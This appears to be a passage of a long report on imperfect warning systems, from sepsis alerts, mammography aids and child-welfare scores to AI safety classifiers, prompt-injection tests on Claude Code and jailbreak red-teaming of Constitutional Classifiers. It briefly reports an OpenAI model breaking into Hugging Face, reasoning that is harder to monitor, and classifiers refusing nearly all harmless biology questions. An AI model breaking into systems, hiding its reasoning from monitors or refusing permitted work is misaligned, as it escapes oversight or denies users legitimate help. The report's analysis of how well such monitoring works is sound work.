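A test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, shows little about the classifier because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each on several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but even with no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or less than once in 720 attempts.

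The same test included Codex, OpenAI's rival agent. Automatic review reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against it from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. The day after Anthropic published these results, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment would still have run, and asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

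### The maker's interest and its advice

Anthropic designed or commissioned most of the favourable tests and published them in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It gains commercially if customers let its agents run for longer, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Anthropic did publish the 17% miss rate, which it called "the honest number", but its commercial interest is still a reason to look for outside replication, especially of the tester experiment, which has the largest effect and depends most on its setting.

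Even in that announcement, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In one experiment, however, people missed 86% of dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that result if people read more carefully when they choose to examine a few critical commands than when a dangerous one appears among dozens of routine prompts. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, which is a reason not to assume it.

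Users can split approvals between the classifier and themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people but still lets the classifier handle his other commands. Reserving human approval for a few kinds of action keeps the prompts rare, which should limit fatigue.

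## Field studies of warning systems in hospitals, air traffic control and child welfare

The tests of Claude Code's classifier mostly counted the commands it stopped, which is only an indirect measure of harm avoided. Hospitals, air traffic centres and child-welfare agencies have used imperfect warnings for much longer, and they record what happens afterwards. Their records give a better idea of when a warning helps staff in ordinary work, although few of the studies assigned the warning at random.

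### Two sepsis alerts with opposite reputations

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save the patient, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals use software that scans patients' records and alerts staff when the risk looks high. One such program, the Epic Sepsis Model from the health-records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

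Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared those scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, their counts give this table:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
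| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alert caught a third of sepsis cases and went off for 17% of patients without sepsis, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Just under 7% of all patients had sepsis, compared with 12% of those who triggered the alert.

Most of the alert's correct warnings were also redundant, because staff had already given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients. The alert therefore found someone whom staff had missed in 1 of every 38 patients it flagged. If checking a patient takes five minutes, staff would spend a little over three hours to find each of those 183. That may be worthwhile for a chance to prevent a death, but only if staff keep checking carefully after dozens of false alarms, which the study didn't test.

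Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team measured 0.63. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, the University of Michigan's health-policy institute. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model developed that way can score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis, which is of little use to those doctors. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites an evaluation in which the model's score fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These scores are probably areas under the curve, where 50% is no better than chance. A safety classifier validated on conversations that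 users had already reported could look better than it is for the same reason.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the other alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Roy Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other flagged patients. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, so the adjusted rates were roughly 14% and 18%.

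Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow or missing ones and has no group treated without the system. The two groups may have differed from the start. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out, a team may have responded late because it was overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert. Doctors might also have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with textbook symptoms. Suppose that 12% of textbook patients and 22% of puzzling ones die, however quickly anyone responds. If 75% of the fast group and 45% of the slow group were textbook patients, the death rates would be 14.5% and 17.5%, a gap almost as large as the one in the study. Statistical adjustment removes such a gap only to the extent that the records capture what made the patients puzzling. Doctors may also respond fastest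 to the sickest patients, which would make fast responses look less effective than they are.

The two alerts differed in how many sepsis cases they flagged and how often clinicians responded, as well as in how researchers studied them. In a companion paper, Katharine Henry and colleagues (2022) reported that TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for Epic's model in Michigan, though the two teams defined sepsis differently. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the TREWS alerts. At one large health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Some staff may have read an alert and acted on it without clicking to acknowledge it.

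The same article suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and doctors helped to design it. That is plausible, but neither study tested it. The Michigan study didn't measure effects on patients, and the Hopkins study had no comparison group without alerts, so the two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from the alerts themselves and how much from the way staff responded to them.

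### Hiding the alert from some patients' doctors

A trial can measure the effect of showing an alert by computing it for every patient and showing it for only some. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, reports a trial of this kind in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland. The trial had 598 patients, according to Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*. For about half of them, chosen at random, doctors saw the alert and a pharmacist was notified. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The main outcome was the number of days alive and out of hospital over four weeks, and Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports medians of 24.1 days with the alert and 22.5 without it. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

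The Ohio Hospital Association's *November Sepsis Presentation* (2021), which contains the trial team's slides, identifies the alert as Epic's. The product that looked weak in Michigan therefore seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi argued in a MetroHealth announcement that recent studies had judged the score in isolation, which isn't how hospitals use it. But his trial, run at a single hospital, tested the alert and the pharmacist's notice together, so the benefit may come largely from the pharmacist pressing for antibiotics.

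*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial of a much cruder alert, based on a bedside rule that counts three warning signs: low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes the design, in which all 45 wards began with the alert hidden. Every two months it went live in five more wards, in random order, and both the nurse and the physician then had to acknowledge each alert. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that the trial included 60,055 patients in five hospitals. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

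This trial is the best evidence that an imperfect sepsis warning can save lives, and it suggests that a simple signal is enough if someone has to respond. But wards only ever switched from hidden to live alerts, so the patients with live alerts came later on average, and the trial began in October 2019 and continued into the Covid pandemic. The result therefore depends on how well the statistical model separated the alert's effect from everything else that changed.

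Before-and-after studies have the same problem, and they lack the random order that helps with it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments, before and after nurses began to receive alerts from a model called COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* puts the fall in sepsis deaths at 17%, but that figure would also include the effect of any other improvement in care over those two years. Many studies don't measure outcomes at all. Only three of the 11 studies reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did.

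### One model in four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the four, the researchers set each system's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's rounded figures.

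| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold score | False-alarm rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 3.5 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 5 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 10 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 15 |

The new version beat the old one everywhere. At the same hit rate, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis. But a flag from the same product was about four times as strong as evidence of sepsis at MetroHealth as in Michigan, and a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different hit rate. The researchers suspect that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that starts during a long and complicated stay. They recommend that every hospital check the model on its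 own patients.

The 60% hit rate overstates the model's performance because it leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before blood count results were available. The model has no reliable score for them. They made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the hit rate there to 42%.

The alerts could also have affected the true labels. A patient counted as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to do both. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but the old version was already sending alerts that could have affected the earlier labels too. The study didn't measure whether the new alerts saved lives.

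### Breast-screening software, old and new

Radiologists in the United States have had computer help with reading mammograms (breast X-rays) since the late 1990s. The early programs, known as computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on the image. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) studied 43 centres that had screened 222,135 women, to see what changed in the seven that adopted the software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. The table shows their results alongside those of MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI screening described earlier.

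| Study | Hit rate, without → with | False-alarm rate, without → with | Cancers found per 1,000 women or scans, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, adopting centres | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 4.15 → 4.20 |
| Lehman | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| MASAI | 73.8% → 80.5% | 1.5% → 1.5% | 5.0 → 6.4 |

In Fenton's seven centres, the rise in the hit rate could easily be due to chance, but the rise in false alarms was not. Radiologists called back about 30 more healthy women per 1,000, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Lehman's larger study found no benefit either. Among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software, the hit rate was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This could happen if radiologists look less carefully where the software has marked nothing. But they used the software at some centres and not at others, so other differences between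 the centres could also explain the gap.

The newer trial has better results and a better design. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first 80,033 women, the increase in cancers found fell just short of statistical significance. Later figures in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* show a 29% increase, with no significant rise in false positives.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also estimated misses by counting interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next and include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This result met the trial's standard for "not meaningfully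 worse" but wasn't enough to show an improvement.

The old software marked many healthy scans, and the new software is certainly more accurate, but the two were also used differently and compared with different baselines. The American programs added marks to a scan that one radiologist was already reading. In Sweden, the AI system also directed a second radiologist to the riskiest scans, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The Swedish comparison group had two radiologists for every scan and far fewer false alarms to begin with. No study has tested the old software in the new role, so we don't know whether it failed only because its signal was poor.

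*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, but they chose when to use it, so the comparison is weaker than a trial. The software's "safety net" issued a warning only after a radiologist had called a scan normal that the software rated highly suspicious, so the warning couldn't influence that first judgment. It issued 3,959 warnings, and about 5% of them led to a cancer diagnosis, which amounted to 204 cancers that a radiologist had just missed.

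### Alarm fatigue

Hospital staff call the cry-wolf effect alarm fatigue. The best evidence comes from Christopher Bonafide and colleagues, who filmed nurses and bedside monitors at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and timed the responses. Their first study (2015) covered 36 nurses and 210 hours of video. It found that 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly the more of these non-actionable alarms they had heard in the previous two hours.

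The second study (2017) was larger and didn't find that link. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, or about 1 in 235. Nurses took a median of about 10 minutes to respond, and the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. Responses slowed by about 15% with each hour of a shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8, which fits a habit of responding more slowly, learned over months. If one of a patient's earlier alarms had needed action, the next response came in about half the usual time. Nurses responded to alarms for deadly heart rhythms in just over a minute. They had learned which alarms needed a fast response, and responding slowly to an alarm that is almost never right may be sensible.

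Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied pop-up reminders in the electronic records used by 112 primary-care clinicians. The odds of a clinician acting on a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Clinicians who get many reminders also tend to have sicker patients and less time, so the number of reminders may not be the only cause of the drop.

Air traffic control is the main counterexample to the claim that frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones. Controllers' radar displays have a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are about to come too close. Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed the aircraft's tracks and the controllers' actions around 495 real alerts. About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers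 at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

The simplest explanation is that more than half of these alerts were true, compared with 1 in 235 of the alarms in the children's hospital. Controllers can also judge an alert at a glance because both aircraft are on the screen, while a nurse may have to walk to another room. False alerts could still matter in ways the study didn't detect, since it covered a small number of centres and conflicts that end badly are so rare that 495 alerts would be unlikely to include one.

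Of those two differences, the share of correct flags probably matters more for people who review an AI monitor's flags. In the example used throughout, 7% of the agent monitor's flags are right, so its reviewers' situation is closer to the nurses' than to the controllers'. Silencing repeated alerts reduces interruptions but can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour silence after each sepsis alert and found that there were far fewer alerts, but the share of correct ones was still low.

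### A faulty score in child welfare

The clearest case of staff resisting incorrect automated scores comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records of the family's contacts with welfare services, courts and health care. A score of 18 or higher for the risk that a child will have to leave home is labeled "mandatory", and workers then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

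For a time, some of the model's inputs were wrongly recorded as zero, so the score workers saw could differ from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores. An ethics board would be unlikely to allow an experiment that showed workers wrong scores deliberately. The data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

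The workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. After it was introduced, the county still investigated about 45% of reports, but it investigated 71% of those whose correct score was high, up from 58%. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" on the screen, and 57% of those given that label only because of the fault.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. A report whose correct score made investigation mandatory was about as likely to be investigated even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators largely agreed with the workers. In the 11-to-15 group, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the other families they visited.

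These results don't prove that anyone noticed a fault. A worker who weighed the score alongside the phone call and the family's file would produce the same pattern without ever thinking that the score was wrong. The study also doesn't show whether the faulty scores did more harm than having no score. The researchers couldn't reconstruct which wrong scores the tool would have shown for reports made before it existed, so nobody knows how many of the wrongly labelled reports workers would have investigated anyway. Workers still investigated 57% of those reports, so many families got an investigation that the correct score wouldn't have made mandatory.

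De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to two features of the job. Workers still heard the call and could look up the county's records, which held the correct values even while the model was receiving zeros. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its scores. Showing workers the model's inputs might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records.

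The hotline workers also judged every report themselves, whatever its score, so they could catch a dangerous case that the model had rated as safe. This deserves as much credit. People who review only flagged ChatGPT conversations can correct false alarms but can't catch what the classifier missed. Access to the evidence isn't enough, though, since the pilots in the simulator experiments had correct instruments and still followed a wrong aid. The difference may be that the hotline workers' main task was to judge the report, while the pilots also had to fly an aircraft.

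### Whether doctors lose skill

If experience of working without a tool protects people from its errors, that protection could wear off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres began using an AI system that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than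 2,000 colonoscopies.

One good reason for caution is that nobody assigned patients at random to the unaided examinations, so doctors may have used the AI system for the patients they thought most likely to have growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors were busier too, and hurried doctors find fewer growths. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first.

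The detection rate with AI raises a further doubt. At 25.3%, it was lower than the same doctors had achieved unaided a few months earlier, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise the rate. Either the doctors' own skill had fallen by more than the AI system could make up, or the patients or working conditions had changed. A change in patients or working conditions would also explain much of the drop in the unaided examinations. The study justifies further research into loss of skill, but does not yet provide a good estimate of its size.

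Even if relying on the AI system makes doctors worse at finding growths without it, the system could still be worth using. Suppose that it raises a doctor's detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, and that relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. The doctor would then find growths in more patients overall as long as the system was on for more than 43% of examinations. This calculation assumes that the system's misses are no worse than any others. If doctors lose the ability to spot the growths that the system tends to overlook, they will also miss more of them when it is on, and the gain of 8 points will shrink.

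A better study would switch the AI system off on randomly chosen days over several years, and compare its users with doctors who had never used it. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise leave open whether workers at the Allegheny County hotline who have never done the job without the score would override it as skillfully as their longer-serving colleagues did.

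## Published records of AI moderation and misuse detection

Researchers have been able to check the warnings used in hospitals and child welfare against what later happened to patients and families. Companies that run large AI and content services rarely learn what their users go on to do, and most of their published figures describe only cases that a classifier flagged.

### From a flag to a ban

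OpenAI says it detects threats of violence on ChatGPT by scanning what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known forbidden files. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversations and accounts, and refer signs of serious real-world harm for a more thorough investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it judges the risk to other people to be imminent and credible. That judgement became controversial after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

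Users can appeal a ban from OpenAI, but the company tries to close a banned user's other accounts and prevent new ones. A false alarm that review doesn't catch can therefore shut someone out of the service entirely.

OpenAI's description of this process includes no error rates. The easiest one to publish would be the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, because reviewers already make those decisions. It would show roughly how often a flag is right.

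### One user in 100,000

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 by OpenAI's count, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). If a safety classifier wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of those users each week, it would wrongly flag 12,000 people. That hypothetical rate is one-thousandth of the 1% false-alarm rate of the agent monitor in the earlier examples.

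The share of flags that are right depends on how many users are dangerous, which nobody knows. Suppose that one user in a million plans violence in a given week and that the classifier catches 80% of them. It would find 960 of the 1,200 users planning violence, and about 7% of its 12,960 flags would be right. The share is the same for the agent monitor because, although each flag here is a thousand times stronger as evidence, the danger is also a thousand times rarer.

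At ten minutes each, 54 full-time reviewers could read all of these flags. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 12 million wrong flags a week, enough to occupy 50,000 reviewers. An operator of this size therefore needs a very strict threshold for alerting a person, and a stricter threshold makes the classifier miss more real cases.

People can't realistically read everything. If each user had one conversation a week that took a minute to read, reading them all would occupy half a million people. AI agents pose the same problem. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face, a researcher concluded that people can't realistically monitor agents without using more AI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Without a classifier, most of this activity would get no review at all, so even a poor classifier can be an improvement if its false alarms do little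 harm.

### What the Constitutional Classifiers cost

Anthropic has published more than most AI developers about the classifiers that protect its Claude models from jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. These classifiers block answers without human review, so false alarms directly affect users.

| | First generation (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
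| Harmless queries refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Where Anthropic measured refusals | 5,000 sampled conversations | one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attempts that would have got past the model's own training. An earlier prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

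Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that wrong refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That fall is less certain than it looks, because the 0.38% was an increase of only 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, which *Constitutional Classifiers* reports was not statistically significant. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the successor, describes it as a refusal rate on production traffic. If it includes correct refusals, the true false-alarm rate is below 0.05%.

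Someone who sends 20 harmless queries a day would be wrongly refused about once every 13 days at the old rate and once every 100 days at the new one. But false alarms are more common in some subjects than in others. The first generation wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a hard exam set (see the first section), so a chemistry student would have been refused far more often than a novelist.

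Computing costs matter because the operator pays to screen every query, though very few are dangerous. If answering a query costs one cent, screening a million of them would cost $2,370 with the first-generation system and about $100 with its successor. If only one of those queries were dangerous, the operator would be paying that amount for one chance to stop it. The successor saves money by running a very cheap check on every query and a more expensive one only on those that look suspicious. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the older system's computing cost and refusal rate had limited how widely it could be deployed.

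Testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the successor. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden questions. Anthropic converts this to 0.005 per thousand queries. That figure counts distinct weaknesses per attempt and is not a miss rate, since an attacker who finds one weakness can use it repeatedly. In a public trial of the first generation, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model. Four of them got past the safeguards on all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Four is a tiny number relative to the number of chats, but anyone could have used the universal jailbreak if it had become public.

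### Wider margins on newer models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with much stronger skills in biology and computer security, and set its classifiers to block more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. In this report's terms, Anthropic lowered the threshold. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, and the user is told.

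According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, which counts queries rather than sessions. For example, a classifier with a 0.05% chance of blocking each query independently would trigger in about 1% of 20-query sessions.

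The average also doesn't show which users are affected most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the model refused about 35%. Both findings are compatible with Anthropic's figure. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or security and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

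Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update reduced these blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research with both peaceful and dangerous uses, but it doesn't report a hit rate from before or after the update. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reduction comes from better discrimination and how much from a higher threshold.

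Anthropic reports in the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model, that its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Such comparisons show the direction of change, but a hospital or security firm choosing a model would need the false positive rate for its own kind of work.

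### YouTube without most of its reviewers

YouTube's classifiers normally send suspicious videos to human reviewers, but the Covid pandemic kept many reviewers at home in 2020. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let the software remove videos unchecked, rather than remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check. It knew that the software would take down some videos that broke no rules.

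It removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, more than double the previous quarter by its own account. In violent extremism and child safety, where it accepted the least accuracy, removals more than tripled. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* give the figures for appeals:

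| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

The reinstatement rate doubled, which is good evidence that removals had become less accurate. The change in volume is harder to interpret because the number of removals varies a lot. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives a total of just under 9 million for the same months of 2019, so the 2020 figure was only 27% higher.

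The number of wrong removals is much less certain. Creators appealed against less than 3% of removals. If every uncontested removal was right, the software made 161,000 mistakes, or 1.4% of removals. If uncontested removals were wrong as often as contested ones, it made about 5.6 million. People who know that they broke the rules are probably less likely to appeal, which suggests the number is below 5.6 million. But YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most videos removed without human review, so their creators had less reason to appeal.

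The lower figure also seems far too low because, in a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software had removed even two million such videos without review, that would be about twelve times the number reinstated. But it may have removed only the videos it scored as most suspicious, so this comparison casts doubt on the lower figure without giving an estimate of the true one.

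YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video, though the creator loses views in the meantime, but it can't undo an extremist video's effect on people who have watched it. This favours a low threshold for removal. Deciding how low also requires knowing how many harmful videos the extra removals caught, which can't be determined from the appeals.

### What appeals and complaints leave out

Appeals come only from people whom the system acted against. A user whose dangerous conversation passed unnoticed has no reason to contact the company, so appeals can't reveal the miss rate. The number of appeals is also an imperfect measure of false alarms, because it depends on how easy it is to appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that Instagram users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020 and none in the second. Instagram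 still removed more than 380,000 such posts in the second quarter, according to EFF, but the pandemic had severely limited its appeals process.

Individual complaints have similar limits. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user tanwe describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of candidates for security jobs, which contained phrases such as "exploit development". The story is plausible, since a classifier for hacking would look for such phrases, but outsiders can't verify it. The user also reports that OpenAI rejected the appeal with a form letter. If the ban was a mistake, an error count based on successful appeals would miss it.

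*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a safeguard that, without telling the user, made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop rival language models. People can't complain about a safeguard they don't notice, so a lack of complaints about the original design would not have shown that false alarms were rare. Anthropic later changed the safeguard to switch to an Opus model, as its other safeguards do.

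Transparency reports mostly count actions taken. OpenAI's report under European law, for example, covers terminated accounts and the moderation of particular features. Readers can easily mistake such counts for the share of all violations caught. In Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), YouTube says its software first found 95% of the problematic videos it removed. If 200 videos break the rules, the software finds 95, users report 5, and 100 stay up, then the software has found 95% of the removed videos but fewer than half of those that broke the rules. YouTube's later claim to detect "94% of all violative content", quoted in TechRadar's *YouTube releases data on removal of rules-breaking videos*, is probably also a share of removed videos.

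User reports provide some independent evidence of what moderation software misses. If people report 100 harmful videos and the software had already flagged 60 of them, its hit rate on the kind of video that people report is about 60%. This works less well for chatbots. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user reports among its methods, but usually only the user sees a ChatGPT conversation, and a person planning violence is unlikely to report their own. For child sexual abuse, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that human experts review a case only when a classifier flags it.

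### Auditing what nobody flagged

The direct way to measure misses is to have people label a random sample of everything, flagged or not. YouTube does a version of this. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it samples video views, sends the videos to reviewers, and calculates the share of views that went to videos that broke the rules. The first published figure, for late 2020, was 16 to 18 views in 10,000, according to MediaPost's *New YouTube Metric Shows Percentage Of Views From Content That Violates Policies*. NZ Herald gives 63 to 72 in 10,000 for late 2017, and Google (2022) gives 10 or 11 for the third quarter of 2022.

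These figures include bad videos that neither the software nor users had reported, which makes them more informative than any count of removals. They still aren't a miss rate, because they leave out the harmful views that removals prevented. An operator who audits unflagged cases can calculate the hit rate itself:

hit rate = confirmed hits / (confirmed hits + estimated misses)

Barnett (2021) judged Google's method "thoroughly sensible" in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, an outside review that Google paid for and the consultancy Analysis Group published. Barnett also warns that a simple random sample, though unbiased, can leave a sizeable margin of error. To measure a rate of 17 in 10,000 to within 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to watch videos from about 650,000 views.

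Rare dangers are far harder to audit. In the ChatGPT example, the classifier misses 240 people among 1.2 billion users, or 1 in 5 million. If reviewers read the conversations of 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged users, they would almost certainly find none of the 240. They could then be 95% confident only that the classifier missed fewer than about 36,000 people, so its hit rate could still be below 3%.

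Sampling by score helps. Suppose that half of the 240 are among the 1.2 million unflagged users with the highest scores. An audit of 100,000 from that group would find about ten, enough to show that the threshold lets dangerous cases through and to estimate roughly how many score just below it. It would miss the other 120, whom the classifier scored as ordinary, so a smaller random sample from the rest is still necessary. In every such audit, strangers also read the private conversations of thousands of innocent people, a harm to weigh against the value of the measurement.

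A single audit can't establish whether a classifier will remain reliable, because the signal it relies on can weaken. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It describes the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

### Layered filters and false assurance

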